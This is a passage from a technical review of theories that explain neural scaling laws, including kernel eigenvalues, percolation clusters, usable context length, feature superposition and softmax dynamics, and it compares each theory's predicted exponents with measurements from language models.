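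This is relevant to neural networks because an extremely wide network, with suitable starting values, learns the same function as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. The network's parameters barely change during training, so its features stay as they were at the start.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived how the error on each pattern shrinks as the number of examples grows. Each additional example removes a larger percentage of the error on patterns with larger eigenvalues, so the learner acquires the patterns roughly in order of eigenvalue, from largest to smallest. When many patterns share an eigenvalue, learning them takes about as many examples as there are patterns in the group, and the error can fall in visible steps. With 20-dimensional data and one common kernel, the error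 dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, the sizes of the first two groups. A learner can therefore improve abruptly even if it has no discrete skills, only groups of equally learnable patterns.

The formulas also agreed closely with networks of finite width, including one trained on images of handwritten digits.

A smooth power law results if the eigenvalues themselves follow one. Bahri and colleagues take the $i$-th largest eigenvalue to be proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha_K)}$. After $D$ examples without noise, the learner has fitted roughly the first $D$ patterns, and the loss comes from the rest:

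$$L(D) \propto \sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+\alpha_K)} \propto D^{-\alpha_K}$$

The quantization model has the same sum, with use frequencies in place of eigenvalues, but its exponent for data is different. Hutter's memorising learner learns about only one item from each example, so it can't learn a rare item until that item appears in the data. In kernel regression, each example gives some information about every pattern, so $D$ examples are enough to learn about $D$ patterns, and the exponents for data and model size are both $\alpha_K$.

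Smoothness connects the kernel theory to the manifold theory. If the kernel has $t$ continuous derivatives on a $d$-dimensional manifold, its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as $i^{-(1+t/d)}$. Bahri and colleagues argue that the eigenvalues of typical kernels fall no faster than this, which gives $\alpha_K = t/d$. The exponent is smaller in higher dimensions because there are more coarse patterns to learn before the fine ones.

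The exponent also depends on the function to be learned. Suppose the $i$-th pattern accounts for a share of the target function proportional to $i^{-u}$, and its eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-v}$. Bordelon and colleagues show that the error then falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of $u-1$ and $2v$. With $u = 1.2$ and $v = 1.5$, for instance, the exponent is 0.2, and it would stay the same if the kernel's eigenvalues decayed faster or slightly slower. The error can fall slowly because the target has a long tail of weak patterns, even if the kernel suits it well.

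Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, build on the same kind of analysis. They assume noisy data and eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-r}$ with $r > 1$, and obtain a data exponent of

$$\frac{2q}{2q + 1/r}$$

where $q$ measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel. (The paper's statement of the assumption has $i^{-1/r}$, but its formulas need $i^{-r}$.) They call $1/r$ the redundancy of the data and conclude that less redundant data would give faster scaling. In a mixture of several kinds of data, the kind with the slowest decay determines the exponent.

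The word "redundancy" is a little misleading, since data that repeat themselves usually vary in few directions and have eigenvalues that fall quickly. More importantly, redundancy alone can't explain why language models scale slowly. Because $1/r$ is below 1, the exponent exceeds $2q/(2q+1)$ however slowly the eigenvalues fall. With $q = 0.5$, it stays above 0.5. To get the value of 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for data, $q$ has to be below about 0.2, so the target function must be rough as well. The exponent depends on two unknowns, $q$ and $r$, and nobody has an independent measurement of both for a language model.

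### Why fixed features may be a poor guide

Kernel theories assume a measure of similarity that stays fixed during training, but a language model learns its own. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue that theories with fixed features offer limited guidance because models come to represent grammar and meaning during training.

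This objection is serious because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are about $10^{39}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, so almost every long context in a test set is new. In a new context, a learner whose similarity measure ignores grammar has little basis for predicting what comes next, while one that has learned that "the old dog" and "a young cat" play the same role in a sentence can apply what it knows about one to the other. Earlier work cited by Cagnetta and colleagues found that kernel methods and shallow networks fail to learn even simple artificial grammars efficiently, while deep networks succeed.

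Bahri and colleagues had already found that learned features give noticeably larger scaling exponents than random ones. Bi and Calhoun extend their formula to transformers that learn features, but they assume that the decay of the eigenvalues stays within fixed limits during training. The main question is whether it does in language models. If training changes the decay, the exponent depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

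### One manifold or many clusters

The manifold and the list of skills may be two cases of a single theory. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) begins by noting that a language model has to do different things in different contexts, such as writing a sonnet, writing Python code or choosing a chess move. He represents the possible inputs as points on a many-dimensional grid and connects two neighbouring points if the same function handles both. A connected group of points, or cluster, is a region where one function applies.

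Brill assumes that the connections are random, because a general-purpose learner receives inputs in a format that has no special relation to the task. The statistics of random clusters are well known from percolation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes, for example, when water can seep through porous rock. The clusters are all separate and finite until the share of connected neighbours exceeds a critical threshold, above which one huge cluster dominates the grid.

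Above the threshold, most inputs belong to a single connected structure, and scaling works as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. At the threshold, there are clusters of every size, and their sizes follow a power law. Brill treats each cluster as one quantum, and so derives the power law in how often quanta are used, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed.

In percolation theory, the size of the $k$-th largest cluster in six or more dimensions is proportional to $k^{-2}$, so the second largest is a quarter the size of the largest. In the notation of the quantization model, this means $\alpha = 1$, which gives a scaling exponent of 1 for model size and 1/2 for data.

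Each cluster is also a fractal of dimension 4, on which the network has to approximate a function. A network can therefore learn a quantum more or less accurately. A growing network does best if it adds parameters to the largest cluster until adding them to the second largest would reduce the loss more, then divides them between the two, and so on. The slower of the two processes, reaching new clusters or refining the function on old ones, determines the overall exponent. For networks that compute piecewise linear functions, refinement has an exponent of $4/4 = 1$, as does reaching new clusters, so model scaling at the threshold lies on the border between the two theories. For data scaling, reaching new clusters is the slower process.

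These exponents are too large for language. The size exponent is hard to compare, because Brill counts independent degrees of freedom and leaves open how they relate to parameters. The data exponent doesn't have this problem, and the model's value of 1/2 is well above the 0.28 for language. The single-manifold regime can produce smaller exponents, because the dimension there can be far above 4. Taken literally, the model would therefore put language above the threshold, where there is no sequence of quanta.

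Brill's percolation model probably shouldn't be taken too literally. The derivation is for squared error on numerical labels, and Brill's tests used artificial data generated from percolation simulations. The assumption of random connections is also doubtful for text, since people choose words so that related sentences share them. The model does show that discrete clusters and smooth approximation can coexist in one dataset, and that a network can switch from being limited by one to being limited by the other.

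### How much context the data can support

Cagnetta and colleagues calculate the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data from a property of text that researchers can measure directly, which none of the theories above does. A model predicts better when it can use more of the preceding text, and in their theory, additional data helps mainly by extending how far back the model can usefully look.

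A model can learn to use a token $n$ positions back only if that token's influence on the next one is visible in the training data. To measure the influence, Cagnetta and colleagues take every pair of tokens in the vocabulary and compare how often the two occur $n$ positions apart with how often they would do so by chance. For tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$, the difference is

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = P(\mu \text{ and } \nu \text{ occur } n \text{ apart}) - P(\mu)P(\nu)$$

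The differences for all pairs form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. In text, this value falls with distance $n$ roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

A finite sample also contains accidental correlations. In a training set of $P$ tokens, their typical size is proportional to $P^{-1/2}$, as with any average over a random sample. The real correlation at distance $n$ stands out from this noise when $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than a constant times $P^{-1/2}$, so the model needs a number of tokens proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. Turned around, this gives the longest usable context:

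$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The other ingredient is how much a longer context improves prediction. Let $H_n$ be the conditional entropy of the next token given the previous $n$, which is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees only those $n$ tokens. As $n$ grows, $H_n$ falls towards a limit $H_\infty$. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap follows a power law, $H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$, which goes back to a 1990 proposal about the entropy of written language.

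If the model makes nearly ideal use of the context available to it, its loss is close to $H_n$ at $n = n^*(P)$. Substituting one power law into the other gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto \left(P^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The data exponent is therefore $\gamma/(2\beta)$. It is large if the entropy approaches its limit quickly as the context grows (large $\gamma$) and correlations weaken slowly with distance (small $\beta$). The formula has no adjustable constant and does not involve skills or a manifold.

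### Measurements on two collections of text

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

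With the TinyStories values, ten times as much text makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long and reduces the loss above the limit by about 35%.

The correlation exponent comes from counting pairs of tokens. The entropy exponent is harder to measure because long contexts rarely repeat, which makes counting them useless. Cagnetta and colleagues instead used the losses of trained models. A model that sees $n$ previous tokens can't have a loss below $H_n$. For short contexts, the loss stopped falling as the training set grew, which suggests that it had almost reached $H_n$.

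This means that $\gamma$ is not quite a measurement of text alone. If it reflected some peculiarity of transformers, the theory would partly be predicting one aspect of a model's loss from another. As a check, the TinyStories measurement was repeated with several kinds of transformer, with Mamba (a language model of a different design) and with a method based on counting phrases, and the curves agreed. The WikiText value is less well supported because it uses only the first three context lengths.

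They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on different amounts of text from each collection, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. On TinyStories, a fit to the five smallest training sets gave an exponent between 0.177 and 0.195, which agrees well with the predicted 0.185. The fitted exponent declined as they included larger training sets, and with twelve sets it was between 0.149 and 0.175, which barely overlaps the predicted range. On WikiText, a fit to all eight training sets gave 0.147 to 0.161, which is within the predicted range, although that range is wide. The LLaMA-style results were also compatible with the prediction.

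A more demanding test looks at each context length separately. The theory implies that the loss for predictions from $n$ tokens has the form

$$L_n(P) = n^{-\gamma}\,\ell\!\left(\frac{P}{n^{2\beta}}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the same function for every $n$. Plotted against the amount of data, the losses for different context lengths form a family of separate curves. If one multiplies each loss by $n^{\gamma}$ and divides the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$, the curves should fall on top of one another. For the GPT-2-style models they did, on both collections, and the match became visibly worse when $\beta$ was outside its measured range. This is better evidence than the overall exponent, because many theories could produce a value near 0.185 but few predict how the curves for 5 and 50 tokens of context are related.

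The LLaMA-style models were an exception. Their curves matched best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. Cagnetta and colleagues note that the overall exponent still agreed with the prediction, and they leave the discrepancy for later work. But a $\beta$ of 0.65 would imply an overall exponent of 0.25, so the two tests support different values of $\beta$ for these models.

The exponents also need care in comparisons with other work, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the whole loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a floor. Their exponents are therefore more comparable to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095 for data than to Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28. If $H_\infty$ is a large part of the loss, the exponents for the reducible part are larger. In the settings searched, the models also made at least eight passes over each training set, whereas the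 large models behind the published scaling laws mostly saw each token once.

### What the context theory assumes

The derivation assumes that once there is enough data to detect the influence of tokens, say, 20 positions back, the model learns to use them quickly compared with the time it takes for more distant tokens to become usable. If the loss from imperfect use of the available context falls as $P^{-\delta}$, the overall exponent is the smaller of $\delta$ and $\gamma/(2\beta)$. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\delta$ for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories, and it was larger than $\gamma/(2\beta)$ in every case. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would then have smaller exponents on the same text.

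So even here, the data determine the exponent only for networks that learn well enough. Cagnetta and colleagues compare this to universality in physics, where very different materials behave identically near a phase transition. Deep architectures might likewise share an exponent and differ only in the constant that multiplies the power law. They also allow that some architectures could do better. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learned an artificial hierarchical language from less data than the correlations between pairs of tokens would suggest.

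Networks don't always need pair correlations to learn. In the parity task from the quantization model, no single bit gives any information about the answer, yet networks still learn the task. For the theory to hold for language, any distant text that helps predict what comes next must contain individual words that also help. This seems plausible for most text, since a passage about sailing makes "harbour" more likely for a long time afterwards. The matching curves suggest that it holds over short distances.

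The main limitation is that the usable context in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, enough to cover grammar and a few sentences. Current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the result extends that far. One reason for doubt is that correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond, and the prediction uses only the first. If the theory is right, the learning curve for such text should change slope once the usable context passes that point.

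The theory also covers only training limited by data. Cagnetta and colleagues checked that larger models would not have achieved a lower loss, which removes the effect of model size from the measurements. The exponent for model size therefore needs its own explanation.

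## The view that scaling reduces interference between overlapping features

One explanation of the exponent for model size is based on the network's width. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and probably many more concepts, in a residual stream that is usually only a few thousand dimensions wide. The directions that represent these features therefore overlap and interfere with one another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that wider networks make smaller errors largely because their features overlap less. If they are right, a larger network can do better than a smaller one without representing any additional features.

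### A toy model with adjustable overlap

The argument rests on a toy model, adapted from one that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. The toy model compresses a long list of numbers into a short one, then approximately reconstructs the original. The long list has $n$ entries, one for each feature, and nearly all of them are zero. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and its strength when active is a random number between 0 and 2. In most of the experiments, an average of one feature is active at a time.

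Each feature has a vector $W_i$ with $m$ entries, where $m$ is the width and is much smaller than $n$. The model multiplies the vectors of the active features by their strengths and adds them up to get a hidden vector $h$. It then estimates the strength of each feature as

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $b_i$ is an adjustable constant, the bias. The loss is the squared difference between the estimates and the true strengths, summed over all features.

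The length of $W_i$ shows whether the model represents feature $i$. In the trained models, most lengths were close to either 1, for represented features, or 0, for missing ones. To control how many features the model represents, Liu and colleagues used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With enough weight decay, the vectors of rare features vanish and the model keeps roughly as many features as it has dimensions, which is called weak superposition. A reversed version pushes every vector towards length 1, so the model represents all the features and their directions have to overlap, which is called strong superposition. This let them change the amount of overlap without changing the data.

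### Loss from missing features

Suppose that under weak superposition the model represents the $m$ most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored feature adds the square of its strength to the loss whenever it is active, and that square averages 4/3. The loss is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the missing features:

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i$$

If the frequencies fall as $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the sum is proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. With $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. The quantization model has the same sum, with missing quanta in place of missing features, but its $\alpha$ is one less than the $\alpha$ here, which is the whole exponent of the frequencies.

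The toy models' losses closely matched the total frequency of the features they did not represent, and the exponents were near $\alpha - 1$ in the models closest to the ideal case. The loss did not follow a power law when the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, so in this regime a power law in the loss requires the frequencies to follow one too.

### Loss from overlap

Under strong superposition, every feature is represented, and the error comes from interference. If only feature $j$ is active, with strength $v$, the reading for another feature $i$ is off by $v\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$ before the bias and the ReLU are applied. Because the loss is a squared error, the relevant quantity is the squared overlap $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$.

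If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are random vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, and we choose the coordinate axes so that the first points along $W_j$, their overlap is the first coordinate of $W_i$. The squares of the $m$ coordinates of $W_i$ add up to 1, and $W_i$ is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages $1/m$. The typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is about 0.032 for $m = 1{,}000$ and 0.016 for $m = 4{,}000$. Quadrupling the width halves the typical overlap and divides the squared overlap by four, so the loss falls as $1/m$.

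Training can make the overlaps more even, but it can't make them much smaller on average. For $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, a result called the Welch bound says that the mean squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, this corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.0313, while random vectors have 0.0316.

The bias doesn't change the exponent either. A slightly negative bias cancels small amounts of interference, but it has to be about as large as the typical overlap, and it lowers the readings of active features by the same amount. The remaining error is again of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so its square is of order $1/m$.

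This argument does not depend on how often each feature occurs. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the measured exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when the frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At the same width, the models with strong superposition also had lower losses than those with weak superposition.

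### Steep frequency distributions

The exponent does depend on the frequencies when they fall very steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5. An arrangement in which all pairs of vectors overlap equally can hold at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors, or about half a million for $m = 1{,}000$. In the toy models, the number of strongly represented features was close to this limit. The remaining, rarer features were crowded together, with overlaps that hardly shrank as the width grew. In the worst case, their part of the loss is proportional to their total frequency:

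$$\sum_{i>m^2/2} i^{-\alpha} \propto m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$$

The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and $2(\alpha-1)$. With $\alpha = 1.75$, for example, the loss falls as $m^{-1.5}$.

Liu and colleagues present this rule as an observation, and their explanation of it is incomplete. If one part of the loss falls as $1/m$ and another as $m^{-1.5}$, the total should eventually fall as $1/m$, because the part that falls more slowly comes to dominate. An exponent of 1.5 is possible only if the interference among frequent features also shrinks faster than $1/m$. Liu and colleagues suggest that training gives the most frequent features more room when the frequencies are very uneven, but they can't predict where the exponent switches between the two values. When they made the models wide enough to spread out all the features, the exponent still rose above 1 for steep distributions, though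 by less than the rule predicts, so the crowding of rare features can't be the whole explanation.

### Evidence from four families of language models

To compare the theory with real models, Liu and colleagues examined models from four openly available families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the output layer as the matrix $W$. This layer has one vector for each token, and a token's logit measures how well its vector matches the final state of the residual stream.

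The vocabularies are much larger than the widths, yet none of these vectors had a length near zero, so all the language models are in strong superposition by the toy model's criterion. The researchers rescaled the vectors to length 1 and computed the overlap between every pair in each model. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, but with so much scatter that they did not fit a line. They also counted tokens in four collections of text and found that the frequencies fell with an exponent close to 1, well within the range where the toy model's loss falls as $1/m$.

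Language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error, but when the overlaps are small, this loss can be written as a series in the overlaps. Liu and colleagues argue that the first-order terms add up to a quantity set by the data, since tokens that fit the same contexts end up with similar vectors. The lowest-order term that depends on the width is then the squared overlap, which again gives $1/m$. The calculation assumes that the final state of the residual stream points exactly along the correct token's vector, so it leaves out errors made in earlier layers.

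They then measured each model's loss on the four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

with the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

The published exponent for the Chinchilla models relates loss to the number of parameters, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the theory. In those models, the number of parameters $N$ grew with width as $m^{2.52 \pm 0.03}$. The power is above 2 because the wider models also had more layers. Using a parameter exponent of 0.35 ± 0.02 from the replication of the Chinchilla study,

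$$N^{-0.35} \propto \left(m^{2.52}\right)^{-0.35} \approx m^{-0.88}$$

with an uncertainty of 0.06 in the final exponent.

Both values are close to 1, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Width, depth and the number of parameters increase together in these families, so a fit against width can't show that width caused the improvement. Any theory that gives an exponent of 0.35 for parameters also gives 0.88 for width, whatever its mechanism. Liu, Liu and Gore accept that processing in the layers also adds errors, and they suppose that those errors shrink at a similar rate because developers keep width and depth in balance. The measured overlaps are also inconclusive. Random vectors have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$ too, so the measurement mostly shows that the token vectors are spread over the available dimensions.

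In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues object that the analysis covers only the output layer and counts only tokens as features. It includes no measurements from the intermediate layers, where features can represent much more abstract properties. They conclude that the results support a particular interpretation of the output layer but don't identify why the whole network's loss falls. They suggest that a better test would be whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

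Changing the amount of superposition in a language model would be another direct test. Liu and colleagues predict that encouraging superposition would let smaller models match larger ones. They cite nGPT, a transformer design that trains faster than the standard one. It keeps the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, much as their reversed weight decay does. But nGPT also fixes the length of the hidden states, so its faster training can't be attributed to superposition alone.

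### When a network represents every feature

The 2025 experiments used weight decay to impose strong or weak superposition, and did not explain why language models end up with the strong kind. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied how the kind of superposition depends on the width and on the average number of active features, $E$. It used the same toy model, at first with all features equally frequent.

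With 10,000 features and $E = 50$, the features in narrow models split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. The vectors in one group had lengths of order 1, and those in the other had lengths close to zero. Wider models represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all of them. The loss changed slowly with width below this width and fell approximately as $1/m$ above it.

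The transition comes from a trade-off. Averaged over inputs, ignoring a feature costs about $\tfrac{4}{3}E/n$, whatever the width. If the model represents every feature, each one costs about

$$\frac{2}{3}\,\frac{E^2}{nm}\ln\frac{n}{E}$$

because of interference, and this cost shrinks as the width grows. The two costs become comparable when $m$ is of the order of $E\ln(n/E)$, which is about 265 in this example. The exact critical width also includes a constant factor that depends on how much the feature strengths vary.

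The formula gives a plausible reason for strong superposition in language models. If a model had a million features and 100 of them were active at once, $E\ln(n/E)$ would be about 920, less than the width of most large models. But nobody has reliable values of $n$ and $E$ for a language model, so this is only an illustration.

Uneven frequencies raise the critical width, because the model represents the rarest features last. They also lower the loss, because frequent features take up more of the available space and are subject to less interference. Guo and colleagues derived the reduction in loss only for slightly uneven frequencies.

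Their results differ from the earlier ones in how the loss depends on the number of active features. They found that above the critical width, doubling $E$ roughly quadruples the loss, whereas in the 2025 experiments the loss was roughly proportional to $E$. This may be because the new theory assumes a large number of active features, while the earlier experiments had at most about 7 on average. The exponent for width is about 1 in both sets of results.

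### Superposition and training time

In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how overlap affects the speed of learning. In their toy model, a "student" network learns to multiply each of 1,024 feature strengths by its own fixed number. Feature $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ and its fixed number is $i^{-s}$, so later features are rarer and less important.

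Without superposition, the student learns each feature separately, at a rate proportional to its frequency, so the loss comes from the rarer features, as in Hutter's memorising learner. Each unlearned feature contributes an amount proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+2s)}$, and the same steps as in Hutter's model give

$$L \propto t^{-(\alpha+2s-1)/\alpha}$$

and the experiments agreed closely with this exponent. When all features are equally important ($s = 0$), it equals Hutter's exponent for data, which is only about 0.09 for $\alpha = 1.1$.

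The result changed when the student had to work with a compressed version of the features, 128 to 512 numbers long. In the middle of training, the loss fell approximately as $1/t$, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $s$. The compression mixes frequent and rare features, so every update affects many features at once. The student therefore reduced the errors on all the features together instead of learning them one after another. The improvement was temporary, because a compressed student can't reach zero loss and its loss eventually levels off.

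Chen and colleagues did not derive the exponent of 1. Their analysis of a simplified linear model explains why all features are learned at similar rates, but a single rate would normally produce exponential decay rather than a power law. The $1/t$ behaviour appeared only when the model included the ReLU and the bias. Their final losses fell with width as $m^{-1.30 \pm 0.01}$. They describe this as consistent with the earlier work on superposition, but it is noticeably steeper than $1/m$, and the frequencies they used did not fall steeply enough for the exception to apply.

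An exponent of 1 for training time is also much larger than the exponent found for language models. If a model sees each token once and the batch size is constant, training time is proportional to the amount of data, so we can compare the 1 with Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent of 0.28.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, obtain a value much closer to this from a mechanism that does not involve overlap between features. They attribute the slow improvement to the combination of softmax, the final step that converts logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss. Their toy model has only an output layer, which learns to reproduce the probabilities given by a fixed "teacher" layer. The teacher's distributions are peaked, meaning they give nearly all the probability to one option.

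To produce peaked distributions, the student needs large logits. Let $\lambda$ be the typical size of its logits. Training from small initial weights quickly turns the student's weights in roughly the right direction, and after that it mainly increases $\lambda$. The student still makes substantial errors on inputs where its two highest logits are nearly tied, and the share of such inputs is proportional to $1/\lambda$. The loss is therefore proportional to $1/\lambda$ as well, and its slope to $1/\lambda^2$. Since gradient descent changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the slope,

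$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{\lambda^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \propto t^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \propto t^{-1/3}$$

Each increase in $\lambda$ makes the next one slower. The law holds while $\lambda$ is large but still well below the teacher's value. It fails for flat distributions, where the loss falls roughly exponentially.

In experiments with 128 options and a well-chosen learning rate, the loss followed the predicted curve and the logits grew as $t^{0.38}$, slightly faster than predicted. The one-third law also appeared in some runs with weight decay, where the logits hardly grew. In those runs the student must have improved by changing the direction of its weights, which the derivation above doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues also examined Pythia models at different stages of training. They report that the models' next-token distributions are peaked enough for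 the theory to apply and that their loss follows the one-third law.

The two theories of training time can both be correct for their own toy models, because one model is trained with squared error and the other with cross-entropy. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, and if both processes operate in the same network, the slower one will eventually account for most of the loss. The one-third law is therefore the better candidate for language models, but it is not evidence that superposition determines how fast they learn.

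### Overlap in the network's response

The output layer is easy to examine because its features are known tokens. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, tried to measure overlap across an entire network without identifying its features. They calculated how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, then used the results to calculate how similar the output's responses to different inputs are. These similarities form a matrix, and $F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. $F$ is large if the network responds strongly to small changes or if its responses to different inputs overlap. Sun and colleagues call this kind of overlap "gradient superposition".

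They first varied the amount of training data for a toy model with 1,000 features and a width of 2. The test loss and $F$ rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, and both peaked at 500 training examples. Linear regression, a simpler case, shows how this can happen. If the training data barely constrain some direction, fitting noise along it produces a large coefficient, which adds equally to the test error and to $F$. Without noise, however, learning more of the true signal can raise $F$ while the error falls.

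They trained language models with 152 combinations of width and depth at twelve sizes, from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. Among the best combinations at each size, the correlation between loss and $F$ was 0.97. This could simply be because larger models have lower losses, so comparing models of equal size is more informative. Among models of equal size, the correlation was at least 0.95 at every size from 10 million parameters up, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million.

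These correlations fit the idea that better-shaped networks have less interference, but they don't establish it, because $F$ combines the strength of the responses with their overlap. A network that ignores its input has an $F$ of zero. In the toy experiment with the most training data, always predicting the average gave a slightly lower loss than the trained model, so a low $F$ need not mean that a network represents its features well. In the language models, parameter count alone predicted the best validation losses better than $F$ did. Sun and colleagues say that showing cause and effect would require changing how much errors are amplified while keeping the architecture fixed, or changing the architecture while keeping compute fixed.

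## Which measurements separate the explanations of scaling

The explanations in the last three sections concern different resources, so some of them can be true at once. The table lists the main explanations, along with an account of depth from the same research group as the superposition theory.

| Explanation | Resource | Predicted exponent | What must be true of the data | What must be true inside the network |
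|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | Parameters | $\alpha$ | Use frequencies follow a power law | Skills are separate, and the network learns the most used first |
| Discrete skills | Data, steps | $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | Same | Same |
| Data manifold | Parameters, data | At least $4/d$ | Inputs vary in $d$ independent ways | The network fits a smooth function more finely as it grows |
| Kernel eigenvalues | Parameters, data | Depends on the kernel and the target | Patterns weaken as a power law | Features stay fixed during training |
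| Usable context | Data | $\gamma/(2\beta)$, or 0.14 to 0.19 | Correlations and entropy fall as power laws with distance | The network quickly learns to use whatever context the data support |
| Superposition | Width | About 1 | Many features, with frequencies that don't fall too steeply | All features are present and overlap |
| Peaked softmax | Steps | 1/3 | Most predictions have one clear favourite, and a few are near ties | The logits of some softmax keep growing |
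| Averaging over layers | Depth | 1 | Nothing specific | Layers make similar corrections with independent errors |

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes that the layers of a language model make many similar small corrections to the residual stream and that the errors in those corrections partly average out, so the loss due to limited depth falls as $1/\ell$ in a network with $\ell$ layers.

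An exponent of 1 for width $m$ is compatible with the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured for parameters. The number of parameters $N$ is proportional to $m^2\ell$, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as $N^{1/3}$, and a loss that falls as $1/m$ and $1/\ell$ falls as $N^{-1/3}$. Nor does the superposition theory's exponent for width conflict with the context theory's exponent for data. Liu and Gore simply add the contributions to a floor $E$:

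$$L = E + k_1 D^{-1/3} + k_2 m^{-1} + k_3 \ell^{-1}$$

A scaling law for training steps is easier to confuse with one for data, because most large models see each token only once.

The theories disagree about whether the data must contain a power law, whether the exponents are the same for every dataset, and how the exponent for data relates to the exponent for parameters.

### Does the data need a power law?

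In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on sequences with no power law in them. They built a graph of 8,192 nodes with about 53,000 links placed at random. A walker moves repeatedly from its current node to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the nodes it visits serve as the tokens in the training sequences. The model has to predict the next node. The best possible prediction depends only on the current node, because each of its neighbours (about 13 on average) is equally likely to come next.

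The networks had two layers and saw each sequence once. For each configuration, Barkeshli and colleagues tried 14 learning rates with three random seeds and kept the best result. The loss fell towards its floor as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. As a control, they fitted exponential curves to the same losses, and the power law's mean squared error was about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

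They also biased the walk so that transition probabilities fell exponentially with rank. The exponents hardly changed, and the power laws became cleaner. A graph with a few highly connected hubs, which does contain power laws, gave similar results to the random graph, though the fit for parameters was slightly worse.

The researchers then moved towards language in stages, training networks first on text generated from word-pair frequencies alone, then on text generated by small transformers, and finally on real web pages. The ± values give the spread between separate fits. The last column applies the discrete-skill formula $a/(1+a)$ to the measured parameter exponent $a$.

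| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Data exponent expected from discrete skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random graph | 1.03 ± 0.13 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Text from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.47 ± 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Web text | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 0.41 ± 0.09 | 0.33 |
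| Web text, standard training setup | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.26 |

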